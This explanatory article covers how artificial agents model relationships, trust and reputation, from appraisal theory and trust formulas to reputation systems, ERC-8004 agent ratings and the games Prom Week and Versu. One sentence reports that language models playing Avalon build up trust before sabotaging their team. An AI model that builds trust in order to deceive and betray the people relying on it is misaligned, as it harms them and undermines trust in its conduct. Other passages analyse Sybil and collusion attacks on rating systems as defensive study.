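# How artificial agents model relationships, roles and past dealings, and how this shapes their plans and conversation

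## What an agent's social model contains

Many artificial agents keep track of the others they deal with. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effect, and uses that feedback to adjust how it acts next. An agent's social model is the information about other agents, and about its ties to them, that it stores or infers and uses to decide what to do and say. Game characters, companion robots and negotiating programs can have one. So can language-model agents, in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) produces the decisions and the words, usually with added memory and tools.

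Suppose that agent A is putting together a budget report and needs someone to check the figures by Friday. B has checked A's figures ten times and delivered the last check two days late. C is a stranger, and all A knows about C is that B recommends them. A has to pick one of the two and then write the message asking for help. Quite different kinds of information could tip the choice:

| Kind of information | In this scene | Possible effect on A's plan | Possible effect on A's wording |
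|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship: one agent's stance toward another | A likes B | Give B another chance | Informal, with a mention of earlier work together |
| Role: a position that brings expectations | B is the team's official checker | Go to B, or ask B to hand the job over properly | "As this quarter's checker, could you..." |
| Status: rank relative to another agent | B outranks A | Let B decide who does it | A request, with no instruction in it |
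| Emotion | B seems embarrassed about the delay | Offer B a smaller piece of the job | No mention of the delay |
| Interaction history: what the two did and said before, and how it turned out | Nine checks on time, one late | Keep B, but set the deadline a day early | One plain sentence about the delay |
| Reputation: what a group believes about a member | B speaks well of C | Try C on a single page first | "B suggested I write to you" |

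The last row is awkward because C's only reputation comes from B. A has to decide how much to trust B's recommendation, and a late delivery is weak evidence about that. B could be a slow worker but an excellent judge of other people's work, or could be recommending C to get out of the job. An agent that keeps a single overall score for B can't separate these possibilities.

### Two agents, two records

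Relationships are directed: A's stance toward B and B's stance toward A are separate things, and they needn't match. A designer might write them down like this:

```
A -> B
  liking:       +0.4   (scale from -1 to +1)
  trust:         0.7   (scale from 0 to 1)
  type of tie:   colleague, B is senior
  events:        nine checks on time; one check two days late;
                 recommended C

B -> A
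  liking:       -0.1
  trust:         0.9
  type of tie:   colleague, A is junior
  events:        A complained to the team leader about the late check
```

If agent B finds agent A reliable but slightly annoying, a single "friendship" score for the pair would not record both judgments. It therefore could not be used to predict that B will answer A's message promptly but coldly.

The direction also matters in rules that use such records. *A logical model of Theory of Mind for virtual agents* (2014), which concerns simulated job interviews, includes a rule that *a* gloats over *b* if *a* believes that something has happened, believes that *b* is averse to it, and dislikes *b*. The rule does not depend on what *b* thinks of *a*.

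The numbers above are invented. Some real systems use a formula to calculate trust from past outcomes. Others store sentences about past events instead of numbers, and the agent searches these when it needs them.

### From observation to outcome and back

A record does nothing until the agent uses it. The systems in this field differ a great deal in their machinery, but most of them run some version of the same loop:

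1. **Observe.** B's check arrives on Wednesday. A had asked for it by Monday.
2. **Interpret.** A works out what happened: the check is late, and B is responsible.
3. **Update the record.** A lowers its trust in B and adds the event.
4. **Retrieve.** A new job comes up, and A looks up what it has on B and C.
5. **Plan.** A decides to ask B again, with an earlier deadline.
6. **Speak.** A writes the message. (In many systems this step includes physical or game actions too.)
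7. **Observe the outcome.** B accepts, refuses or doesn't answer, and the loop starts over.

*Une architecture cognitive et affective orientée interaction* (Pellier, Adam and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot controller that stores its own beliefs and goals separately from those it attributes to the human. Its perception module classifies each spoken sentence as one of 38 conversational acts, such as a promise, a refusal or a reproach. The controller derives emotions from the stored beliefs and goals, then chooses an intention by a fixed order of priority: expressing an emotion, meeting a conversational obligation such as answering a question, and pursuing the overall purpose of the dialogue. For example, the robot thanks a helpful person before it continues booking train tickets.

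A planner then looks for a sequence of utterances and physical actions that achieves the intention. If it finds none, the controller drops the intention and picks another.

Language-model agents have looser versions of these parts. Mou, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *From Individual to Society*, surveyed simulations that use such agents and found four usual components: a profile of the agent, a memory, planning and action. The agent can write to its memory, retrieve from it, and use "reflection" to condense many stored events into a general conclusion, for instance that B is reliable except near the end of a quarter. Some agents also infer the other party's feelings and likely behaviour before choosing an action, which Mou and colleagues call empathetic planning. The language model itself keeps nothing between calls, so the code around it, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness,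 has to save the record and put the relevant parts back into the prompt.

Step 2 deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because if A wrongly concludes that B was careless, A records that conclusion and retrieves it as a fact from then on.

### Emotion as a judgement about events

Designers who want to specify how an entry like "A is angry with B" arises mostly use appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion results from judging an event against one's goals and standards. They favour the version that the psychologists Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published in 1988, known as OCC after their initials. *A formal model of emotion triggers* (Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer, 2011) attributes OCC's popularity among computer scientists to its clear structure. This makes it convenient, but the paper also notes that psychologists have little consensus on what exactly an emotion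 is.

OCC distinguishes 22 types of emotion by what the person attends to. The consequences of an event are desirable or undesirable, given one's goals. Someone's action is praiseworthy or blameworthy, given one's standards. An object is appealing or unappealing, given one's tastes. Gratitude and anger each combine the first two judgements:

- **Gratitude** is joy plus admiration. In the example that Steunebrink and colleagues use, Bob gives Alice a necklace. Alice wanted it (a desirable outcome) and thinks well of the giving (a praiseworthy action), so she is grateful to Bob.
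- **Anger** is distress plus reproach. B's check arrives late, A's report slips, and A thinks that colleagues should keep their deadlines. The outcome is bad for A and the action breaks a standard, so A is angry with B.

The "plus" also implies that the person must connect the action with the outcome. If a power cut delayed A's report, A could be distressed about the report and disapprove of B's lateness without being angry with B about the report.

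In this scheme, every emotion is about a particular event, action or object, so Alice can be grateful for the necklace and disappointed that it isn't the one she had hoped for.

Past dealings affect how intensely an agent reacts to another agent's actions. According to Ortony, Clore and Collins (2022), in *Reactions to the Actions of Agents*, a chapter of the book's new edition, reproach depends partly on how far an action departs from what one would expect of that agent in that situation. B's first late check after nine punctual ones should therefore provoke more reproach from A than another late check from someone who is always late, even though B is still a much better choice for the next job. If an agent has both an emotion and a trust score, the two can favor opposite choices, so its designer has to decide which one governs the plan.

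Programs usually implement a simplified version. In the robot of Pellier and colleagues, agent *i* is grateful to agent *j* for an outcome φ when

$$Goal_i\,\varphi \;\wedge\; Bel_i\,Resp_j\,\varphi$$

or, in words, when *i* has φ as a goal and believes that *j* is responsible for φ. The praiseworthiness condition has gone. If B finished A's report by copying a competitor's figures, OCC would give no gratitude, because A disapproves of the action. The robot's rule would give gratitude, and a separate rule would give reproach alongside it.

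"Gratitude" here refers to two conditions in memory and a number for intensity. The label doesn't show whether the robot feels anything, and Pellier and colleagues put quotation marks around "felt" when they write about the robot's emotions. Labels such as "trust", "liking" and "anger" don't show this in any other program either, and neither does fluent language. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a reply that reads as caring from a felt state behind it, which may or may not exist, and treat machine consciousness as an open question.

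### What the other agent believes

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what someone else believes, wants or intends, including beliefs one knows to be false. In the classic test, children hear a story in which Maxi leaves chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to the green one while he is away. The children are then asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. In the original experiment, as van Duijn and colleagues report it, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, against 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. For agent A, the ability matters mostly at the interpretation step. Suppose the deadline had moved from Wednesday to Monday and nobody had told B. Then B delivered on time as far as B knew. A is still distressed about the report, but it has no reason to reproach B and so no reason to be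 angry.

Language models sometimes infer what others believe or will do but fail to use this when choosing their own actions. In one experiment that van Duijn and colleagues describe, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, played a game in which two players do best by taking turns at getting their preferred option. It could predict the alternating pattern when the experimenters asked, but it still chose its own preferred option every round. It played considerably better when prompted to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. A good score on belief questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent will plan well around other people.

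### Why the past matters to a selfish agent

So far A has cared about B's record because it wants the figures checked. The prisoner's dilemma shows why a record would matter even between two agents who care only about their own gain. Say that A and B check each other's figures every week. Each can do it carefully (cooperate) or just skim (defect), and neither sees the other's choice until afterwards. In each cell A's points come first:

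| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns A more points either way, and B is in the same position, so two selfish players who meet once both defect. They get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

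Repetition changes the sum, because B can make next week's choice depend on what A did this week. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* of another one, and that B cooperates until A defects and then defects forever. If A always cooperates, it can expect

$$3 + 3p + 3p^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-p}$$

If A defects now, it gets 5 once and at most 1 per round after that, which comes to

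$$5 + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If *p*, the chance of another round, is at least ½, the first total is at least as large as the second, so with these payoffs a selfish A should cooperate with this B.

The argument requires B to remember what A did and A to expect that B will. It also requires that there be no last round that both players can foresee. Otherwise both will defect in that round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Even then, when all these conditions hold, cooperation is only one of the stable outcomes. Mutual defection is another, because A's best reply to a B who always defects is to defect every time.

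Reputation stretches the same logic to strangers. If B tells C how A behaved, A can lose C's cooperation without ever having met C.

B's rule in this example is also harsh, since a single slip or misunderstanding ends cooperation for good. GPT-4 played in much the same way in repeated games that van Duijn and colleagues review, defecting permanently after one bad round even if the other player later cooperated. In another experiment they review, with 100-round games, the older models Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave opponents who defected only occasionally. Current models may play differently. Designers can set how much an agent remembers separately from how readily it forgives.

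### Records that designers can read, and models they must infer

The record of A's stance toward B is easy to inspect because someone wrote it as a list of fields. Language-model agents can have such records too. In *LifeSide* (2026), a benchmark for digital companions, a simulated user has fields for its hidden thought, its dominant emotion, the events that caused the emotion, and the change in the relationship. The instructions keep these fields separate from what the user says aloud, so a researcher can compare the two line by line.

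A language model can also form an impression of its partner that nobody wrote down. Researchers have to infer this impression from the model's behaviour or, if they have access to its internals, from its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used activations to study three small open models. The researchers asked each model multiple-choice questions about a user whose conversation it had read. They then trained a code of 128 numbers that made a second copy of the model give the same answers when inserted into it, even though that copy had not seen the conversation. Editing the code changed the model's impression of the user. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing the code toward a different trait changed 78% of the answers about that trait, compared with 13% for a random push of equal size.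 The targeted push also changed 37% of the answers about other traits, so its effect was only partly specific to the intended trait. In one example, changing the user's inferred income from middle to low shifted the model's travel suggestions toward cheaper options.

Evidence from reading activations alone is weaker. It usually comes from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a trait from the activations. But a user who mentions grandchildren reveals their approximate age to any reader, so a probe may succeed merely by picking up clues in the text. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examined four influential probing studies, including one on users' demographics, against a baseline computed from the text alone. Some of the claims held up, but others were largely explained by the text itself. A probe's failure to beat such a baseline neither establishes nor rules out that the model has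 formed an impression of its user.

A field from a stored record can appear in a language model's prompt without affecting its output. Researchers can test for this by editing the field and running the agent again. For example, they can change A's trust in B from 0.7 to 0.2, leave everything else the same, and repeat the run enough times to average out chance. If A still chooses B as often as before, and in much the same words, the trust field had no detectable effect on that decision.

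## Trust scores computed from past outcomes

In his doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Marsh (1994) proposed formulas a program can use to work out how far to trust another agent and whether to cooperate with it. Trust values run from -1, complete distrust, to just under +1. Marsh excluded +1 because it would mean blind trust, which in his view isn't trust, since it involves no consideration of the other agent. A value of 0 may mean only that the two agents have just met, which is different from distrust.

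Marsh separated three quantities. Basic trust is an agent's disposition toward everyone, formed by all its past experience. General trust is its trust in one particular agent. Situational trust is its trust in that agent for a particular job: Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport, but not to fly the plane. Agent *x* calculates its situational trust in *y* for job α as

$$T_x(y,\alpha) = U_x(\alpha)\cdot I_x(\alpha)\cdot \hat{T}_x(y)$$

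Here *U* is what *x* stands to gain (from -1 to +1), *I* is how important the job is to *x* (from 0 to 1), and the last term is an estimate of general trust drawn from similar situations that *x* remembers. An optimist uses the highest remembered value, a pessimist the lowest and a realist the average, so agents with identical memories can reach different decisions. Agent *x* cooperates if its situational trust exceeds a threshold:

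$$\text{threshold} = \frac{\text{perceived risk}}{\text{perceived competence} + \hat{T}_x(y)}\cdot I_x(\alpha)$$

Suppose that A puts the gain from having its figures checked at 0.8, the importance at 0.9 and its general trust in B at 0.7. A's situational trust in B is then 0.50. If the risk is 0.5 and B's competence is 0.6, the threshold is 0.35, so A asks B. If the risk rises to 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.55 and A looks for another agent.

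The formulas can give unreasonable results when trust is negative. Suppose A distrusts B completely (-1) and rates B's competence at 0.5, with gain, importance and risk all at 1. Situational trust is then -1 and the threshold is -2. Since -1 is greater than -2, A cooperates with B despite complete distrust and maximum risk. Marsh listed cases of this kind, called some of them nonsensical, and suggested that later versions might remove trust from the threshold. The inputs are also subjective, and the formulas don't determine whether a check is worth 0.8 or 0.6 to A.

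### Counting good and bad outcomes

It is easier to agree on how often B delivered on time. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, built a score from such counts. Suppose that B has some fixed but unknown probability θ of behaving well. Before any dealings, A treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *r* good and *s* bad outcomes, the plausibility of each value is proportional to θ^r(1-θ)^s, a curve that statisticians call a beta distribution. The score is the average of θ under that curve:

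$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta\cdot\theta^r(1-\theta)^s\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^r(1-\theta)^s\,d\theta} = \frac{(r+1)!\,s!\,/\,(r+s+2)!}{r!\,s!\,/\,(r+s+1)!} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

In effect, A adds one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad outcome to the real ones. A stranger therefore starts at 0.5, and a single good outcome raises the score to only 0.67.

If a checker, D, has delivered eight checks on time and two late, D's score is 9/12, or 0.75. A checker with 80 on time and 20 late scores only slightly higher, at 0.79, but A can be much surer of that score because the standard deviation of the curve is 0.04, compared with 0.12 for D. An agent that stores only the score loses this information, so it should keep *r* and *s*.

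An outcome can count as partly good and partly bad. For example, a half-satisfactory check can add 0.5 to each count. Agents can pool their experience by adding their counts together, as long as they don't count the same feedback twice.

The model's weakness is that it assumes θ, an agent's probability of behaving well, never changes (ElSalamouny et al., 2009). But D could take on too much work or decide to cheat. To allow for such changes, Jøsang and Ismail added a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. Before A records a new outcome, it multiplies both old counts by λ. If λ = 1, A forgets nothing, and if λ = 0, only the latest outcome counts.

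D now starts delivering late every time. In the table, we assume that D's two earlier late checks came first, because the order affects the score when forgetting is applied.

| Late checks in a row | Score with nothing forgotten | Score with λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

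The score falls below 0.5 at the third late check with forgetting and at the seventh without it. The gap grows with the length of the good record. Jøsang and Ismail work through a case of 25 good outcomes followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the score returns to 0.5 only after all 25 bad outcomes, but with λ = 0.8 it falls below 0.5 after the fourth.

The price of this speed is a short memory. With λ = 0.8, the two counts together can never exceed 5, so even a perfect record earns at most 6/7, or 0.86, and one bad outcome then cuts it to 0.71. Bad records fade just as fast. An agent that has cheated every time for years needs only four good outcomes to get back above 0.5. There is no generally correct λ, since the best value depends on how often partners really change. (Language-model agents add a complication, because a longer visible history can itself make them less cooperative.)

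### Adding witnesses, rules and references

Counts are no help with a stranger. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, presented FIRE, a system for settings where agents with different owners come and go and no central authority keeps the scores. FIRE draws on four kinds of information about a possible partner:

- the agent's own past dealings with it;
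- reports from witnesses, whom the agent finds by asking its acquaintances, who may refer it to theirs;
- rules about roles, which the owner writes in advance, such as "expect complete honesty from a team-mate";
- references that the partner collected from earlier clients and now presents itself, much like a job applicant.

Each rating runs from -1 to +1 and concerns one aspect of the service, such as quality or honesty. FIRE averages the ratings within each source, giving recent ones more weight. In the published experiments, a rating five rounds old counted half as much as a new one. It then combines the sources:

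$$T = \frac{\sum_K w_K T_K}{\sum_K w_K}, \qquad w_K = W_K\,\rho_K$$

*T_K* is the average rating from source *K*, and *W_K* is the source's fixed importance. Huynh and colleagues set *W_K* at 2 for the agent's own experience and for role rules, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for references. The reliability ρ_K rises with the number of recent ratings and falls when they differ. With the published settings, one fresh rating has a reliability of 0.5, two matching ratings 0.75, and three 0.875.

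Suppose A has tried C once and rated the work -0.4. Three witnesses have each just rated C +0.6, and C presents four recent references, all +1. No role rule applies. A's single experience gets a weight of 1, the three witness reports together get 0.875, and the four references together get 0.47, so the combined score is 0.25. The low weight on references makes sense because C chooses which ones to show.

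Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 service providers, about half of them harmful to deal with. A customer either picked the provider with the highest trust score or tried an unknown one, which it did less often as it learned more. Each transaction was worth between -10 and +10 points to the customer. By the tenth transaction, customers using FIRE gained 5.5 points on average, compared with 3.6 for those using SPORAS, an earlier system that collects everyone's ratings centrally and updates a single score for each agent. Customers choosing at random did worst.

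FIRE achieved this with far fewer ratings than SPORAS, using about 3 per decision after ten rounds compared with 16. Service in this market got worse with distance, so a provider that suited one customer could be poor for another. FIRE gave more weight to the customer's own experience. References made the biggest difference early on. At the fifth transaction, customers using FIRE without references or role rules gained 0.4 points, and adding references raised this to 5.0.

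These results are good evidence that combining sources helps when everybody tells the truth. Huynh and colleagues assumed that all witnesses and referees were honest, which they say is unrealistic for an open market, so the results don't show how well combining sources works when some of them lie.

A score can also determine how much to risk. Suppose a good outcome gains A an amount *g*, a bad one costs it *l*, and *p* is the partner's score. The deal is worth making on average if

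$$l < g\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At a score of 0.75, A can accept a possible loss of up to three times the possible gain, and at 0.9, up to nine times. This assumes that the partner is as likely to behave well when the stakes are high as when they are low, an assumption that a fraudster can exploit.

### How people cheat the scores

Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales beforehand. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through. Language models playing the hidden-role game Avalon also build up trust before they sabotage their team.

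Under the beta formula, fifty honest sales give a seller a score of 0.98, and a fraud on the fifty-first lowers it only to 0.96. Gradually forgetting older outcomes would lower it further, but only after the victim has paid. Weighting each outcome by the value of the deal, which Jøsang and Ismail's system allows, helps more. If a $10 sale adds just 0.01 to the count of good outcomes, fifty of them give the seller a score of 0.6. This disadvantages honest people who sell cheap things, since they can hardly build a record. A patient fraudster can also make a few expensive honest sales first, though this makes the fraud more expensive to prepare.

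A cheat with a low score can escape it by returning under a new name. A seller with two good outcomes and eight bad ones scores 0.25, while a new account starts at 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail avoided this problem by assuming that nobody can change identity. SPORAS, as Huynh and colleagues describe it, gives newcomers the lowest possible score, so a cheat gains nothing by starting again. But an honest newcomer then has the same score as the worst cheat, and may give up before anyone agrees to deal with them. Identity checks avoid that penalty but need an authority that everyone accepts, which open systems often don't have.

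Witnesses can also lie, so the beta system discounts a witness's report according to the witness's own record. If A has had eight good and two bad dealings with a witness, and the witness reports 20 good dealings with C and no bad ones, the report counts as only about three good outcomes. A report from a witness with no record is ignored.

This assumes that a reliable trader is also a reliable witness, which B's recommendation of C showed isn't always true. TRAVOS, another system that Huynh and colleagues review, addresses this by comparing what a witness reported about a partner with what the agent later experienced, and weighting the witness's future reports accordingly. But the agent needs enough dealings of its own to make the comparison, and a witness can tell the truth for a long time so that one lie will be believed. Huynh and colleagues also describe a scheme in which agents buy and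 sell reports at prices that make liars lose money over time. Reports in this scheme can only be 0 or 1, so an agent can't report that a service was mediocre.

Collusion is even harder to guard against, because if a hundred accounts praise one another, each looks like a witness with an excellent record. Digital signatures prove which account wrote a reference, but not that the account belongs to a real and independent customer.

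### Trust in one person and trust in people generally

Some recent simulations give the stored trust values to a language model, which then makes the decision. Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Blueprint to Reality*, used this approach to simulate the political scientist Robert Putnam's theory of social capital, which holds that networks, trust and shared norms help communities solve common problems. Each agent in their system, SocaSim, has specific trust in particular others and general trust in the wider group. (The terms can confuse: SocaSim's "specific trust" corresponds to what Marsh called general trust, and its "general trust" is closer to his basic trust.)

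In each round, some agents propose a joint project. Their neighbours decide whether to join, based mainly on their specific trust in the proposer and on the group's norms. Those who join then decide privately whether to keep their word, and the project succeeds if more than half of them do. Trust rises when agents keep promises or help others, and falls when they break promises or deceive.

Ling and colleagues ran 20 agents for 25 rounds with Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model from 2024. Average specific trust rose from 2.8 to 3.7 out of 5, and average general trust rose from 2.5 to 3.5. Trust remained highest among agents of similar income, education and occupation. When the researchers removed the module that stores past dealings and learns from them, the number of lasting cooperative pairs fell by 73%.

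In a second experiment, 200 agents modelled on survey data about older people in China could adopt a digital care service. Raising the initial trust of the poorer and less educated agents by one point increased overall adoption from 73% to 85% and reduced the number of times agents changed their minds from 51 to 38. This edit-and-rerun test shows that the trust value affected the agents' decisions.

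It is much weaker evidence that raising trust would have this effect on real older people. Ling and colleagues compared the agents with 20 older adults on eight scenarios, and the two groups' average willingness to adopt correlated at 0.97. But the scenarios combined high or low trust, a dense or sparse social network, and the presence or absence of a norm of helping, so a high correlation mostly required both groups to agree that more of each is better. The details matched less well. When trust went from low to high, 33% of the disadvantaged people switched to adopting, compared with 17% of the corresponding agents.

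### Reputation among commercial AI agents

Attacks on reputation matter more when software agents pay each other without a human checking each deal. In January 2026, a public standard called ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public ledger that no single company controls). Anyone can register an agent there, and anyone except an agent's own operators can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers all the registrations and ratings up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a total of about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description and at least one declared service.

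The ratings were in worse shape:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as part of a coordinated group | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The flagged reviewers appear to be Sybils (multiple accounts controlled by one person). The analysis checked whether accounts had received their first money from the same source, so it may also have caught some honest accounts funded by a single platform. Even if the true shares are much lower, a buyer can't rely on these ratings, because more than 98% of them have neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

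The standard also lets reviewers submit almost any number, on any scale. Some ratings run from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, and some entries are revenues in dollars. A program that takes the plain average of *n* ratings with mean *m* can have its result moved to any target τ by one rating of

$$(n+1)\tau - nm$$

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about -155,000 would bring that average to 0. The beta formula would prevent this, because one bad outcome among 1,552 good ones leaves a score of 0.999. It would not stop someone from opening a few thousand accounts at these prices. ERC-8004's designers foresaw the problem. They warned against averaging everyone's ratings and expected separate services to emerge that rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist.

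*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes limiting the possible loss instead of trying to repair the score. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to particular others. A payment goes through only if one or more chains of these links from the buyer to the seller together have enough unused capacity. If honest agents have extended a total of $20 to a fraudster, the fraudster can create a thousand fake identities that extend each other millions, but every payment from an honest buyer still has to cross the links worth $20 in total. Honest agents therefore can't have more than $20 at risk at any one time. Positive or neutral feedback frees the capacity a payment used, and negative feedback removes it permanently.

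That rule lets a malicious buyer attack in another way, by leaving false complaints to destroy the capacity between honest agents. To do this, the buyer must first pay honest sellers and rate them well, and the damage can't exceed a fixed multiple of those payments. In tests on a network built from 2026 Ethereum transactions, with up to 10,000 fake identities, both losses and damage stayed within the limits Zhang and colleagues had calculated.

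Approving a typical payment costs between 4 and 21 cents, which is a lot if the service costs only a few cents. The system also needs a set of agents that everyone trusts from the start, and a new seller has to pay one of them for a first link. A fraudster can still serve customers honestly until they extend it more trust and then cheat them, but they can lose no more than the amount they have extended.

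## Prom Week: characters whose relationships decide what they do

Prom Week, a free computer game from 2012, simulates the social decisions of 18 students in the week before their high-school prom. Crushes, grudges, popularity and old friendships all affect whether a student agrees to a date, so a trust score, which can help an agent pick a reliable partner, is little use here. The player gets a goal, such as finding Zack a date, and pursues it by choosing which student approaches which other student, and how. A program called Comme il Faut (CiF, French for "proper behaviour") calculates what each student would like to do and how the others respond. People wrote all of its social rules by hand.

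### What the program stores

*Social Story Worlds With Comme il Faut* (McCoy, Treanor and colleagues, 2014) lists the kinds of fact that the rules in Prom Week can use. The last column shows the entries for two students, Simon and Naomi.

| Kind of fact | Options in Prom Week | Simon and Naomi |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 3: friends, dating, enemies | Friends |
| Feelings, stored as numbers | 3: buddy, romance, cool | Simon's romance score for Naomi is high, hers for him is very low |
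| Permanent traits | 44, such as competitive or humble | Simon is oblivious and witty, Naomi is attractive |
| Temporary statuses | 34, such as lonely, or angry at someone | Simon has a crush on Naomi, Naomi is popular |
| Past events | 13 labels, such as mean, romantic or embarrassing | Simon mistook Naomi's request for homework help for a romantic advance (embarrassing) |
| Tastes | 4 links between people and things, 10 adjectives for things | Both like scientific calculators, which everyone considers lame |

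In CiF, friendship is mutual, but feelings are directed.

CiF stores each past event with its time, participants, labels and a sentence template. It can use the template to produce "I stole your watch" or "you stole my watch", depending on who is speaking. Writers can also enter events from before the game begins, so that characters start with old grudges.

In CiF, a rule can check for a mean act in the last seven turns, several within some period, or one at any time. A writer can therefore make a rude remark stop counting within a few turns and a betrayal count for the whole game, whereas the beta reputation system discounts all outcomes at the same rate as they age.

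### Asking out a friend's former partner

Leo has a crush on Nina, who used to date his friend Omar and is still angry with Omar. Two turns ago, Leo fixed Nina's bike. (The characters and weights in this example are invented, but the procedure is CiF's.)

CiF first excludes moves that make no sense, such as asking out someone Leo is already dating. For each remaining move, it adds up the weights of all the rules whose conditions are true. For "ask out Nina", these might be:

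| Rule for the person asking | Weight |
|---|---|
| Leo has a crush on Nina | +6 |
| Leo's romance score for Nina is high | +3 |
| Nina used to date a friend of Leo's | -4 |
| **Total** | **+5** |

If "share an interest" scores +3, Leo would rather ask Nina out, which scores +5. Suppose Leo also has the trait "loyal", and a new rule takes off another 3 points when a loyal character pursues a friend's former partner. The score for asking Nina out then drops to +2, and Leo would rather talk about a shared interest.

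The Sims 3, a life-simulation game from 2009, could not use the rule about Omar because its social rules referred only to the two characters involved and did not include history.

The player sees the five moves that Leo most wants to make toward Nina and picks one, or spends points to make him act out of character. Leo's relationships therefore shape his options, but the player has the final choice. Nina's answer depends on a different set of rules:

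| Rule for the person answering | Weight |
|---|---|
| Leo did something nice for Nina in the last seven turns | +4 |
| Leo is friends with someone Nina is angry with | -2 |
| Nina's romance score for Leo is low | -1 |
| **Total** | **+1** |

If any total above 0 means yes, Nina accepts. Without the bike repair in the history, the total would be -3 and she would refuse.

The writers prepared several versions of each acceptance and refusal, every version with its own conditions. CiF generally picks the version with the most demanding conditions that are met, because that version's lines can refer to more of the situation. One version might require a recent nice act and leave a blank in the dialogue for naming it. Nina would then say, "After you fixed my bike, I was hoping you'd ask."

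Next, CiF updates the record. Leo and Nina are now dating, and their romance scores rise. A move's effects can only reach the two people involved, so CiF then runs separate rules for the whole cast. One of these rules could make Omar angry at Leo. CiF then adds the date to the history and recalculates what everyone wants to do.

Some rules depend on the order of events. If Omar insults Leo, and Monica then insults Omar, Leo becomes more inclined to befriend Monica because she has in effect defended him. Her insult would not count in her favor if it came before Omar's.

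Simon's crush on Naomi makes him want to ask her out. His embarrassing mistake makes him less inclined to, but his obliviousness cancels that out. Naomi refuses, partly because popular characters are reluctant to date unpopular ones, especially those who have recently embarrassed themselves. Since the two are friends, CiF picks a version in which she lets him down kindly.

### Roles at a dinner party

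*Versu* (Evans and Short, 2014) describes a system for interactive text stories, some set in a Jane Austen-like England, in which roles determine much more of what characters do. Its basic unit is the social practice, a recurring situation such as a greeting, a card game or a dinner. Each practice has roles and gives whoever fills a role a list of possible actions. In a greeting, one person has several ways to say hello and the other has several ways to respond. At a dinner, the participants can eat, drink and comment on the food. These actions exist only within their practice. A character can play a trump only during a card game, just as saying "I do" marries people only at a wedding.

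Practices also bring expectations. Diners, for example, should be polite about the food and answer when someone speaks to them. Versu marks certain actions as breaches of these norms, and most characters strongly want to avoid them. The player can still insult the wine, but this starts a new practice in which the other diners can disapprove, forgive her, get angry or, in extreme cases, throw her out.

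Several practices usually run at once, so a guest may have to choose between eating, arguing about politics, flirting, and remarking on the soup that Mr Quinn has just spilled. The program tries each possible action, adds up the desires that the result would satisfy, and then undoes the action. For example, the poet Brown gets 20 points for every upper-class man he annoys, so a remark that annoys three of them is worth 60. A character with different desires would have the same options in Brown's place but might well choose another one.

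Versu's characters also judge how well others fill their roles, and they remember why. In one of Evans and Short's examples, the judgement is that Darcy is a bad suitor because he was rude at the dance. Characters can pass these judgements on, as when Wickham tells Elizabeth that Darcy is dishonourable and she believes him. The judgements affect tone as well as decisions. The Bingley sisters show less concern for Jane when she needs looking after, because they don't rate her highly.

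If a character in Prom Week suggested listening to music, another would accept or refuse, and the exchange would end there. In Versu, the whole group can propose dancing or cards instead, take sides and eventually settle on something. Treanor, McCoy and Sullivan (2015) later added social practices to CiF in *Social Play in Non-Player Character Dialog*, so that players could intervene at each stage of a conversation.

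### What players did with them

McCoy and colleagues analysed logs from Prom Week's first three months and found that no two of the 263 playthroughs of Simon's story followed the same sequence of moves. This is weaker evidence of a rich game than it sounds, because ten options per turn allow a million different sequences in six turns, so even players who chose at random would rarely make the same moves.

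The results on goals are more informative. Simon's story has five goals, including making five friends, dating someone, and having the same person as both friend and enemy. Players achieved 610 of a possible 1,315 goals, or 46%, and only one playthrough made no progress toward any. This suggests players could predict the characters' reactions well enough to plan. But McCoy and colleagues didn't compare the players with random play, so it's unclear how much of the 46% was due to skill.

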